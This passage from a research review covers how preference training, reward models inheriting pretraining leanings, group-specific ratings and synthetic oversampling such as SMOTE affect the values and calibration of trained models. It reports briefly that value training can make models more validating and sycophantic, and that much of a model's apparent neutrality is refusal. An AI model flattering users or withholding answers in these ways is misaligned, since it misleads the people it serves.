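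A developer who adds synthetic pairs for a sparse value could therefore see a large effect or none, depending on the training method. But the methods also differed in learning rate, and DPO's was 20 times higher than that of the other two. The researchers attribute SimPO's modest effect to its target margin, because training has little further effect once the chosen answer is sufficiently more likely than the rejected one. If that were the limit, a larger margin should have moved stances further, but they found that changing it made little difference. The low learning rate seems at least as likely an explanation.

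They also report that a larger $\beta$ let DPO move stances further, although in the formula for the optimal policy a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. A larger $\beta$ also strengthens DPO's first updates, so the result may mean that training stopped well short of the optimum. Whatever the cause, a developer can't rely on the formula alone to choose $\beta$.

PPO's weak effect depended on the starting model. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO moved stances toward opposition by 0.36 on average, more than DPO's 0.27. (The appendix gives identical figures for Llama and Qwen here, so one set is probably a copying error.) PPO learns only from answers the model itself writes. A model trained on WildChat often declines to take sides, so it may write too few opposing answers for PPO to reinforce, while a model trained on Alpaca states opinions more freely. If this is right, a few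 SFT examples of a sparse value could make later reinforcement learning much more effective.

The synthetic data was also more concentrated, with all 9,453 pairs about the 11 topics, whereas most of UltraFeedback is about other subjects. This concentration, rather than the wider value gap, could explain some of the larger effect. Training on the original answers to the same prompts would have separated the two.

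The stance labels work least well for family, one of the areas where the survey by Zhang and colleagues found unmet demand. The generator's "support" instruction described inclusive and non-traditional families, and its "oppose" instruction described traditional ones. But GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported "family and relationship values", so an answer praising traditional families could easily count as support. When the chosen answers were traditional, DPO raised the Llama model's measured support by 0.18 and its opposition by 0.20, so the drift toward tradition may have been larger than 0.20.

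*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found more change during preference optimization in Olmo. Claude 4 Opus wrote sample answers to each question, ranging from strongly opposed to strongly in favor of each of two competing values. A model judge placed Olmo's own answers on these scales, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the results into a score for each value. For the ordinary chat model, the scores changed substantially during both SFT and DPO. They changed less during SFT on reasoning examples, and less still during reinforcement learning.

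This may conflict less with the WildChat and Alpaca results than it seems to. A summary from MATS, a program that connects new AI alignment researchers with mentors, attributes most of the change during DPO to Olmo refusing less often. Refusals also made up much of WildChat's neutrality. In both cases, much of the apparent change in values is a change in how often the model refuses to answer.

Stance scores also don't measure side effects. Arora and colleagues found that training models to express particular values could make them more validating and sycophantic. A model trained this way to value family duty might praise whatever the user already planned to do.

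### What reward models inherit from pretraining

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined whether that model's leanings remain after the training on comparisons. They tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma, with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because the answers are single words, the researchers could score a long list of candidates instead of relying on what a model wrote.

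Reward models built on Llama and Gemma ranked words from lists that psychologists use to study agency (freedom, success, ability) and communion (love, family, friendship). Across 27 phrasings of a question about the best thing ever, the Llama group ranked agency words higher than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed in 27 questions about the worst thing ever. The differences were moderate, with group averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d).

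Both groups' highest-scoring words concerned communion more often than agency. On average, five of the Gemma group's top ten words concerned communion and none concerned agency, while the Llama group's top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. On a second set of lists, words about authority and fairness ranked higher in the Llama group, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher in the Gemma group.

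Three of the four Gemma reward models were much larger than any of the Llama ones, and the training data varied across the ten models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the original model. The researchers therefore compared the language models themselves. Llama and Gemma already differed in the same direction after pretraining, before any training on instructions or preferences.

To find the words that separated the two families most, they gave each word the score

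$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\ln q-\ln p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that Gemma gives the word and $q$ is the probability that Llama gives it. The first factor keeps words that neither model would say from dominating the list. If Gemma gave a word 5% and Llama gave it 55%, the score would be $0.30 \times \ln 11 \approx 0.72$. With probabilities of 0.0001% and 0.0011%, the ratio would be the same but the score only about 0.00001.

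"Freedom" ranked first among about 85,500 words and word fragments, and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly grew with model size, so the difference isn't limited to small models.

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same data and settings. With 77,000 pairs from Skywork, a public preference dataset, the gap between the two models narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In separate runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, more data reduced the final gap, and the two models came close together only with about 100,000 pairs.

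That number doesn't apply to other models. Qwen2.5-3B leaned toward communion even more than Gemma, and it still differed from Llama after 106,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method deliberately preserved the original model's language abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

One-word answers are also a narrow test. A reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" might still score a thoughtful answer about staying near a father above a glib one about taking the job. The researchers cite earlier work that found similar patterns in answers of several words, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to single words. They didn't use their reward models to train assistants, so it is unknown how much of the difference would reach users.

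### Whether pretraining fills the gaps in preference data

A natural explanation is that preference pairs contain little about freedom and love, so the reward model keeps what it learned about them in pretraining. The update formula predicts this, since it doesn't correct a feature that never differs between chosen and rejected answers. This explanation would also match Kutasov and colleagues' account of Claude 4, in which the model fell back on habits from pretraining when its alignment data didn't cover a situation.

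Changes in scores during training partly support the explanation. The Gemma reward model's scores rose for words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama model's rose for "families" and fell for "decision". The data evidently contained enough information about these values to bring the two models' scores closer together, but not enough to make them match.

However, Christian and colleagues varied the total number of pairs, not the number relevant to agency or communion. If 1% were relevant, 100,000 pairs would include only 1,000 relevant ones. A more direct test would replace the pairs whose two answers differ in communion with the same number of pairs whose answers don't, and check whether the gap between Llama and Gemma grows.

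Qwen is harder to explain by missing data alone, because its gap did not narrow during training on Skywork and may have widened. Perhaps reward models learn a general concept of a good answer from pairs about topics like cooking or code, and each base model's internal representations determine which values resemble that concept. In that case, pretraining would affect the scores even for values that the preference data cover. The researchers say that finding out how the inheritance works will require tools for examining the models' internals.

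If pretraining does fill the gaps, developers need to know more than how underrepresented a value is in preference data. The same shortage of preference pairs about family could have little effect on a reward model built on Gemma but a larger effect on one built on Llama. Developers could test the base model first and add synthetic examples only for the values on which it is weak.

### Training on different groups' ratings

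Ali, Zhao and colleagues were concerned that developers' norms for alignment may exclude underrepresented worldviews, so in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* they trained models on ratings from different social groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five exchanges between a user and a model without safety training. The participants rated the exchanges for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. All 1,761 exchanges were about gender.

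Men judged the answers less toxic than women did, and conservative and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did. But people within each group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity, where 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, so gender, politics and ethnicity are weak predictors of how a person will rate a given answer.

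The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored their outputs. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

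Relative to the overall effect of training, the differences between groups were much larger for emotional awareness than for toxicity. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between training on men's ratings and training on women's. For emotional awareness, training on everyone's ratings added only 0.083, and the gaps between groups were more than half of that.

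Oddly, the groups that gave higher ratings for emotional awareness produced models that scored lower on it. Participants who see emotional awareness in most answers may give DPO less contrast to learn from. Or GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness may be closer to the judgments of liberal and White participants. Its scores agreed with expert judgments 85% of the time, but this doesn't show whether they match these groups' standards. A lower score therefore doesn't show that Black participants' ratings made the models worse by those participants' own standards.

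Ali and colleagues also tested what to do when people disagree about the same answer, which happened in 85% of cases.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement is useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. Keeping every rating worked substantially better than majority voting, but the cause is less clear because the methods leave different amounts of data. Keeping every rating provides about three times as many ratings as keeping one per exchange, and keeping only unanimous cases leaves about 260 exchanges. Averaging also hides who disagreed, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the benefit may have come from the finer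 detail in the ratings. Moving from a binary scale to a five-point one also strengthened the effect, from −0.198 to −0.242.

A lower toxicity score also isn't evidence that training preserved a minority's values. If a minority found some answers less toxic than the majority did, a model that reflected its view might score worse on this test. The answers also all came from one model, which limits their range. A more informative test would have each group compare the trained models directly, to see whether its members prefer the one trained on their own ratings.

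## When synthetic examples help in imbalanced classification

People who build classifiers for fraud and rare diseases have added synthetic examples to their data for more than twenty years, so their field has much more evidence about the practice than alignment research does. Their problem is also simpler, because the classifier only has to tell a rare class from a common one. For ordinary tables of numbers, synthetic examples have seldom achieved anything that a simpler method doesn't. Language models may generate better examples because they can bring in information from outside the table, but the tests so far are inconclusive.

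### SMOTE and two cheaper methods

The standard generator is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, which Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues introduced in 2002. It makes new cases of the rare class (the minority) by interpolation. It picks a real minority case $x_i$, picks one of that case's nearest minority neighbors $x_j$ (usually from the nearest five), and places the new case at a random point on the line between them:

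$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad \lambda \text{ random between 0 and 1}$$

Suppose a hospital wants to predict a rare complication of surgery. One patient who had it was 60 years old with a blood pressure of 150, and a similar patient was 70 with a blood pressure of 170. If $\lambda = 0.3$, SMOTE adds a synthetic patient aged 63 with a blood pressure of 156 and labels this patient as having had the complication. SMOTE uses only the real cases, so it can't produce a kind of patient outside their range.

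Class weighting makes errors on the rare class count more during training, without adding any data. If 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients had a complication, the hospital can count each error on those 20 ten times. For a flexible classifier with enough data, this multiplies the predicted odds of a complication by ten. A patient with a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9, which become 10 to 9, or a predicted risk of about 53%. A classifier that flags everyone above 50% will now flag this patient.

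The hospital could get the same result by leaving the training unchanged and lowering the cutoff. Multiplying the odds by ten and flagging everyone above 50% picks out exactly the patients whose original risk was above 1/11, or about 9%. That is also the right cutoff if missing a complication is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering the cutoff has the advantage that a predicted risk of 10% still means a 10% chance of a complication.

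### What the benchmarks found

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of SMOTE, usually with evidence that the new one is better. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,511 published comparisons between a new method and plain SMOTE, each on one dataset and one measure. The new method won 1,102, lost 293 and tied 100, and the other 16 had no usable number. Among the comparisons that had a winner, the new method won 79%.

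These results came from the papers that proposed the methods. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported that it performed best overall. In 35 of the 71 studies whose design the reviewers examined, the researchers chose settings based on results from the evaluation data. Only one of the 71 included plain class weighting as a comparison, and only three included adjusting the classification cutoff.

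The 79% also doesn't show whether either method beats adding no data. The review describes a 2019 benchmark by Kovács that made this comparison using 85 methods, 104 datasets and four fairly simple classifiers. It measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random minority case above a random majority case. SMOTE raised ROC-AUC from 0.857 to 0.900 for a support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 for a decision tree. The best variants added only 0.003 to 0.009 more. The benchmark included no strong classifier such as a random forest, however, and a later preprint by Elor and Averbuch-Elor found that balancing the data helps weak classifiers but not strong ones.

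Intharah and colleagues ran their own benchmark on 106 datasets with six classifiers. The table shows how often a classifier performed better with SMOTE than without resampling.

| Measure | What it rewards | SMOTE did better |
|---|---|---|
| G-mean | High accuracy on both classes at the default cutoff | 83.5% |
| F1 | Finding minority cases without many false alarms, at the default cutoff | 61.8% |
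| ROC-AUC | Ranking minority cases above majority cases | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | The same, with more emphasis on false alarms | 34.3% |
| Brier score | Accurate probabilities | 26% at most |

SMOTE did well on measures that depend on the cutoff but no better than chance on ranking, which suggests that it mostly moves the cutoff. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the cutoff directly gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE. SMOTE also hurt TabPFN, a newer kind of classifier pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, with a median loss of 0.017 in ROC-AUC.

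SMOTE can help someone who has a weak classifier, uses the default cutoff and wants to catch more minority cases. Even then, published gains may be overstated. Of 110 applied papers the reviewers examined in full, 46 resampled the whole dataset before splitting off the test cases. Some synthetic training cases therefore came partly from test cases, which made the test too easy.

### Testing synthetic cases against withheld data

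A common way to check a synthetic case is to find its nearest real neighbor in the training data and count the case as valid if that neighbor belongs to the minority class. This check is biased toward counting cases as valid, because the nearest neighbor will often be one of the two real minority cases that SMOTE used to create the synthetic one. For example, SMOTE placed the 63-year-old patient between two real patients, aged 60 and 70, who are still in the training data. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, prove that this bias doesn't go away as the dataset grows.

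Their own test randomly splits each class in half, generates cases from the first half, and finds each synthetic case's nearest neighbor in the second. To check the test, they took datasets with plenty of minority cases, hid most of those cases, ran the generators on the rest, and scored the synthetic cases against the hidden ones. Across 1,040 combinations of method, dataset and degree of imbalance, the new test's estimate of the share of synthetic cases that were invalid was off by 0.04 to 0.05 on average, depending on the dataset, while the old check's was off by 0.13 to 0.59.

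On Pima, a diabetes dataset, 30 of 91 methods passed the old check and none passed the new test. SMOTEFUNA, an earlier method from Hassanat's group, keeps a synthetic case only if it passes the old check, so it always scores perfectly on that check. The new test still classified 31% of SMOTEFUNA's synthetic cases on Pima as belonging to the majority class.

Hassanat and colleagues conclude that synthetic minority data is either redundant or invalid. It is valid when the classes are well separated, but a classifier already does well without it. When the classes overlap, the classifier needs improvement, but many synthetic cases are invalid because they fall where the majority class dominates. In a simulation with 20 majority cases for every minority case, they gradually moved the classes apart. The invalid share of synthetic cases fell from 0.79 to 0.02, but the synthetic cases never improved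 on the best simple alternative.

### What "invalid" means

"Invalid" sounds like "unrealistic", but here it means something narrower. A synthetic case is invalid if a real case with the same features would more likely belong to the majority, given how rare the minority is. Suppose 2% of patients have the complication, and a certain set of symptoms is 20 times as common among them as among other patients. The probability that someone with those symptoms has the complication is

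$$\frac{0.02 \times 20}{0.02 \times 20 + 0.98} \approx 0.29$$

A synthetic patient with these symptoms would count as invalid even if it exactly copied a real patient who had the complication. Because the complication is so rare, a case counts as valid only if its symptoms are more than 49 times as common among patients with the complication as among patients without it.

Hassanat and colleagues also report how real minority cases did on their test. On a dataset of traffic accidents, the test assigned 84% of the real minority cases to the majority class, compared with 85% of the synthetic cases from the median generator. On Pima, the figures were 51% and 49%. By this measure, the synthetic cases were about as good as real ones.

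Hassanat and colleagues approve a method only if fewer than 10% of the examples it generates are invalid, but the real cases failed this standard on all six datasets, which weakens the second half of their argument. If the hospital found another thousand real patients with the complication, those patients would fail too, even though adding them would improve the classifier. Hassanat and colleagues say that a generator with real outside information could meet their standard, but where the classes overlap this much, even a perfect generator would fail its validity requirement. It would be fairer to compare each generator's score with the score of real cases from the same dataset.

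The claim that the methods are redundant has better support, because it doesn't depend on this definition. Hassanat and colleagues compared the methods against three alternatives (no resampling, class weighting and a tuned cutoff) in 17 combinations of dataset and classifier. The best method never beat the best alternative by a statistically significant margin in F1. On the accident data, which has about 12,700 cases, none of 87 methods beat a tuned cutoff with either of two boosted-tree classifiers.

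Results on smaller datasets are less certain. On Pima, which has 768 cases, the best method's gain with logistic regression was 0.035, with a 95% interval from −0.013 to 0.079. That interval includes zero, but a gain of 0.079 would be well worth having. The uncertainty matters because people are most tempted to generate data when they have little of it.

### How generated cases change the odds

Hassanat and colleagues also derive how a generator changes a classifier's predictions. Let $\pi_1$ be the minority's share of the original data and $w$ the amount of generated data, as a share of the original total. Let $f_1(x)$ be how common cases like $x$ are among real minority cases and $g(x)$ how common they are among generated ones. Adding the generated cases multiplies the odds that $x$ belongs to the minority by

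$$1 + \frac{w}{\pi_1}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{f_1(x)}$$

Suppose we add 180 synthetic patients with the complication to the hospital's 1,000 patients, 20 of whom had it. Then $\pi_1 = 0.02$ and $w = 0.18$, so $w/\pi_1 = 9$. If the generator is faithful, $g$ equals $f_1$ everywhere and the odds of the complication rise by a factor of 10 for every patient, just as they would with a class weight of 10.

In practice, generators produce some kinds of cases too often and others too rarely. Suppose 8 of the 20 real patients are much alike and the other 12 are each unusual in some way. A generator might produce typical cases at twice their true rate and unusual ones at a third of theirs.

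| Kind of case | Real | Generated | Odds rise by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 8 | 144 | 152/8 = 19 |
| Unusual | 12 | 36 | 48/12 = 4 |
| All | 20 | 180 | 200/20 = 10 on average |

The classifier will give a risk of 50% to a patient with typical features and a true risk of 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. It will also give 50% to a patient with unusual features and a true risk of 20%, because multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 4 gives even odds. No cutoff can separate these two patients, because they have the same score. A typical patient with a true risk of 6% would even rank above the unusual patient with a true risk of 20%.

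The formula assumes a flexible classifier and unlimited data, so it leaves out one possible benefit. With only 20 real cases, a classifier may fit their accidental features, and interpolated cases might reduce this overfitting. But Hassanat and colleagues found signs of the uneven distortion in practice. After they gave each logistic regression model trained on oversampled data the best possible uniform shift of its log odds, 86% of the models were still worse calibrated than models trained without resampling.

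### Whether the harm to calibration is large

A classifier is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that, for example, about 10% of patients given a 10% risk have the complication. In 2022, van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested logistic regression with SMOTE and with two kinds of random resampling. According to Intharah and colleagues, all three methods made the models strongly overestimate the risk of the rare outcome. None of them improved ROC-AUC, and moving the cutoff gave the same balance between missed cases and false alarms as these methods did.

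Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, looked for the same harm in eight kinds of model, using ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They fully balanced the classes in the training data but kept the original proportions in the test data. SMOTE typically lowered ROC-AUC by 0.01. Brier scores, which average the squared error of the predicted probabilities, typically rose by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the resampling method.

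Liu (2026, not the Liu whose team worked on the 66 values) is less concerned about SMOTE in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*. Across five datasets and two tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees), SMOTE raised the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates, from 0.052 to 0.061. It also raised ROC-AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, though class weighting achieved most of that gain, reaching 0.861.

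The kind of model seems to explain part of the disagreement, as the Brier scores below suggest.

| Study and model | Minority share | No resampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen and colleagues: logistic regression, coronary artery disease | 11.1% | 0.089 | 0.198 |
| Neural network, self-reported diabetes | 13.9% | 0.098 | 0.160 |
| Gradient boosting, sepsis survival | 7.4% | 0.067 | 0.225 |
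| XGBoost, undiagnosed diabetes | 4.0% | 0.027 | 0.043 |
| Random forest, low blood sugar in intensive care | 1.8% | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Liu: tree ensembles, average of five datasets | 1.4% to 34.9% | 0.111 | 0.114 |

Most of the tree ensembles did much better than logistic regression, plausibly because a tree ensemble can treat the small regions where SMOTE adds cases separately, while logistic regression has to raise its predictions more broadly. The sepsis model is also a tree ensemble, but it had only three features (age, sex and number of previous episodes) with which to separate cases. Liu's datasets were also less imbalanced. In four of the five, the minority class made up at least 24% of the data, so balancing the classes multiplied the odds by about three at most, compared with 24 for undiagnosed diabetes.

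Liu also found that the harm is easy to repair. One method, Platt scaling, fits a curve from the classifier's scores to observed frequencies in held-out cases. It cut the calibration error of the SMOTE models to 0.021. A formula that only reverses the change in class proportions did not help. This fits the contamination formula, because dividing everyone's odds by ten would leave them too high for typical patients and too low for unusual ones.

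However, Liu did not apply the same repair to the models trained without SMOTE, so the comparison doesn't show that SMOTE followed by repair is better than repair alone. After the repair, SMOTE's gain in ranking was gone, with a ROC-AUC of 0.848 compared with 0.850 for the models with no resampling. Part of the loss came from setting aside data for the repair.

Average calibration can also hide remaining errors. Platt scaling uses only the score, so it must give the same corrected risk to the two patients who scored 50%. If there are equal numbers of each kind of patient, that risk will be 12.5%, and the calibration error will be zero even though the true risks are 5% and 20%. This may be why Carriero and colleagues, cited by Andersen and colleagues, found in simulations that standard recalibration could not always undo the damage.

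### Correcting a generator's bias

If a developer could measure how the generated cases differ from real ones, training could allow for the difference. Measuring this directly takes many real minority cases, which are exactly what is missing. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning*, measure it on the majority instead:

1. Run the generator on the minority as usual.
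2. Take a random part of the majority, about as large as the minority, and run the same generator on it.
3. Compare the classifier's average loss on the synthetic majority cases with its average loss on real majority cases that the generator did not use.
4. Add the difference to the average loss on the synthetic minority cases.

Suppose a classifier's loss is 0.50 on real majority cases and 0.42 on synthetic majority cases. The synthetic cases are too easy for it by 0.08, so the correction raises its loss on synthetic minority cases from 0.60 to 0.68. The size of the correction depends on the classifier, so it penalizes classifiers that do well mainly on the generator's quirks. Adding 0.08 for every classifier would not change which one has the lowest loss.

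The method relies on what Lyu and colleagues call bias transfer. If $\Delta_1(f)$ is the gap between real and synthetic loss for the minority under classifier $f$, and $\Delta_0(f)$ is the same gap for the majority, the two must be close for every classifier under consideration:

$$|\Delta_1(f) - \Delta_0(f)| \le \varepsilon$$

The generator can be inaccurate, as long as it errs in the same way for both classes. In one example, the classes are mirror images and the generator pulls both toward the center by the same proportion, so the correction is exact.

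The method was tested on heart ultrasound images, where the minority class was patients with severely weak pumping. With ordinary SMOTE, the correction made no clear difference, coming out ahead in 7 of 20 runs. When the synthetic cases were distorted by pulling them toward the average of their class, the correction helped in all 20 runs at every strength of distortion. But both classes were distorted by the same rule, which makes the transfer assumption more likely to hold. The experiment shows that the correction can work when the assumption is roughly true, but it doesn't show how often a real generator meets it.

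### Language models as generators

Interpolation only recombines the examples it starts from. Hassanat and colleagues do not rule out generators that add information, such as auxiliary data or a model of how the cases arise. A language model might be one such generator.

Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Imbalanced Classification*, tested synthetic minority examples on ten tables. They first removed 80% of the minority cases from the training data to see how much of the resulting loss a generator could recover. They then turned each row into a sentence such as "Income is ≥200K, Edu is Bachelor", fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on minority rows and interpolated ones, and had it write new rows. To keep the new rows varied, they gave the model the minority label and a randomly chosen value for one other feature in each prompt.

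| What the classifier trained on | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Reduced data, nothing added | 0.724 |
| SMOTE | 0.451 |
| SMOTE-NC, a version for mixed numbers and categories | 0.758 |
| Three earlier language-model methods | 0.683, 0.718 and 0.735 |
| The new method | 0.800 |
| All the original minority cases | 0.824 |

The new method recovered about three-quarters of the performance lost by removing the real cases, while two of the three earlier language-model methods did worse than adding no synthetic examples. Variety in the examples accounted for much of the new method's advantage, and its score fell to 0.742 without the extra feature in the prompt.

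It is less clear that the language model supplied new information. The comparison included neither class weighting nor a tuned cutoff, and three tables account for about 86% of the average gain over adding no data. On those three, the classifier without added data had F1 scores between 0.11 and 0.47, and a badly placed cutoff could explain much of why they were so low. The score for SMOTE is also suspiciously low. On one table of credit card customers, it fell from 0.967 to 0.070, which is hard to attribute to interpolation alone.

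Text is closer to alignment data than tables are. Timoneda (2025), in *The Synthetic Imputation Approach*, used GPT-4o to write examples for rare categories of political text. One task was to recognize nostalgia in European party manifestos, using a dataset in which 151 of the 1,200 sentences were nostalgic. For each new text, GPT-4o received five randomly drawn originals and wrote something with the same idea but different content and sentence structure. Timoneda then trained a smaller model on the finished dataset to classify texts.

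With at least 75 human examples, adding synthetic ones until the set reached its original size worked about as well as using the full human set. With 50, the scores measured during development were 2% to 4% too high, because the synthetic texts resembled each other and were easy to recognize. Timoneda therefore advises starting with at least 50. Using only the 50 human examples was far worse, so the synthetic texts clearly helped. The comparison with the full human set is more informative than a comparison with SMOTE, because it shows what the missing human data would have added. But the evidence comes from two categories, nostalgic sentences and speeches to foreign audiences, both probably easier to recognize than a moral outlook.

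Theory does not yet settle how far this extends. *Theoretical Foundations of Synthetic Oversampling and Augmentation* (Nakada, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives how much synthetic data can improve performance on each group. It assumes that the difference between real and synthetic data shrinks toward zero as the real dataset grows. That assumption is reasonable for a generator that keeps learning from the new data, but if a developer prompts a fixed model with five examples at a time, a larger dataset won't necessarily remove the model's own bias.

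### What carries over to values

None of these studies trained an assistant on values, so any lesson for alignment data is an inference.

The case for synthetic data is probably stronger for values than for tabular data. A language model can draw on its pretraining to write reasons for family duty that appear nowhere in a developer's dataset, whereas interpolation can only blend existing answers. In the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, asking for diverse values drew out more traditional answers. But the text a model generates may misrepresent the value it is meant to express.

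Hassanat's claim that synthetic cases are invalid where classes overlap gives little reason to avoid synthetic answers about values. A patient either had the complication or did not, but an answer about the job abroad can express family duty and personal freedom at once. No boundary separates the two values, so a synthetic answer can't fall on the wrong side of one. Rarity also doesn't make an answer about duty a bad example of it.

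The contamination example applies better here. Suppose a dataset has 20 answers that express family duty. Eight are about living near a parent, and the other 12 cover different topics, such as sending money home or consulting grandparents before a wedding. If a generator adds 180 answers with the same skew as before, 80% of them about living near a parent, that topic will rise from 40% to 76% of the family-duty answers. The dataset would then have ten times as many answers about family duty, but they would be less varied. Weighting the 20 human answers by ten would keep their original mix, though the model would still train on only 20 situations.

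Reward models can lose calibration in a similar way, because the difference between two Bradley-Terry scores represents the share of people who prefer one answer. In the two-group example, raising the minority from 10% to 40% of the comparisons lowers the predicted preference for taking the job from 82% to 58%. That is an error if the developer wanted the reward model to reflect the actual population, but it is the intended result if the developer decided that the minority's view should count for more. Even then, the scores no longer show how many people hold each view.

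An assistant that writes free text has no classification cutoff to adjust, and the closest simple alternative may be an instruction in the system prompt. Trials of synthetic data for values should compare it with such an instruction and with giving extra weight to the existing examples, since many studies of SMOTE made the mistake of leaving out simple alternatives.

The withheld-data test would be useful for values but is hard to run. It needs answers written by people who hold the value, and the generator must not have seen those answers. This rules out much published text, which may have been in the generator's pretraining data. Without such answers, developers often have a model judge whether generated examples express the value. If the judge is the generator itself, this resembles checking synthetic patients against the same patient records used to generate them.

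A developer with no human sample for a rare value, such as family duty, might borrow the idea behind Lyu and colleagues' correction. The developer could generate answers about personal freedom, a value with many human examples, measure how they differ from the human answers, and assume that generated answers about family duty are off in the same way. That assumption is doubtful, because the generator was probably trained on more good examples of the common value and may distort the rare one more, or differently.

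## What a generator passes on through its synthetic data

A generator can pass distortions to a model trained on its output in at least four ways. It may take a default stance wherever its instructions leave room for one, or rely on a simplified picture of the people it imitates. Its output can also carry traits that nobody could find by reading it, and errors can build up when each new model trains on text from the last one. Few of the experiments on these problems directly concern moral values, so applying their findings to a value like family duty requires further argument.

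### The generator's default stance

A language model asked for a short biography of a nurse, with no gender specified, will probably write about a woman. One such biography does little harm, but training another model on thousands would teach it that nurses are women. Small models trained on Alpaca and WildChat came to express views on immigration in much the same way.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with biographies of people in six professions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,600 examples, and the model itself had written 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them. Six of their prompts deliberately introduced gender bias, for example by comparing men and women directly, while a seventh gave no hint about gender.

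Adding synthetic biographies to the training data made the model better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's, regardless of which prompt had produced the biographies. The model's salary recommendations rose for both men and women, but under most prompts they rose more for men. Of the seven prompts, the neutral one led to the widest disparities in hiring recommendations. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by leaving gender out of the instructions, because the data will then reflect the generator's own tendencies.

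Most of this study concerns deliberate bias, and the model learned from its own output. The results may not carry over to a strong generator that teaches a weaker model.

One team had GPT-4 rewrite answers in a warmer tone. Arora and colleagues warn that this could also bring in GPT-4's other values, so they sorted existing preference pairs instead.

### A flattened picture of a group

A developer who wants examples of a minority's values might ask a model to answer as a member of that group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared such answers from four 2023 models with those of 3,200 participants in the United States. The study covered 16 identities, including Black women, millennials and people with impaired vision. Its open-ended questions included what life is like for members of the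 group, what members think about issues such as immigration, and whether a given message is offensive.

They collected 100 answers from each model for each identity, 100 from people who have that identity, and more from outsiders who imitated the group, to check whether a model sounded like the group or like other people's idea of it. Six measures of similarity and four models gave 24 comparisons per identity, though the measures overlap, so the comparisons are not independent. On the question about daily life, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers than to the group's own in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

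The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five positions on a scale. The scoring may explain part of this, because participants placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. But the models' answers also varied less on measures that compared meaning directly.

Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting the more likely text. That explanation seems incomplete. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data, so samples from a well-trained model should be about as varied as the text it learned from. Training after pretraining can remove variety, as the theory predicts for preference optimization with a small $\beta$. All four models had some of this later training, so the experiment can't separate the two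 causes. If the later training is responsible, a developer might get more varied examples from a base model.

Simple fixes helped only partly. Raising the temperature makes word choice more random, but GPT-4's answers still varied less in meaning than people's, even at settings high enough to produce nonsense. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" usually brought the answers closer to what Black participants wrote, but names helped less with White identities. When the goal was only to cover more kinds of answer, random personas with hobbies and pets worked at least as well as personas defined by race or gender.

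Flattening could produce hundreds of answers about family duty that express respect for one's elders and none from someone who resents the duty but fulfills it. Asking for diverse answers greatly raised coverage in the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, but that doesn't rule out flattening, because coverage measures whether a traditional answer appears, not how many kinds appear.

Flattening may matter less when a model only labels data. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the identity assigned to the model made little difference to whether it judged a message offensive.

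### Traits carried by number sequences

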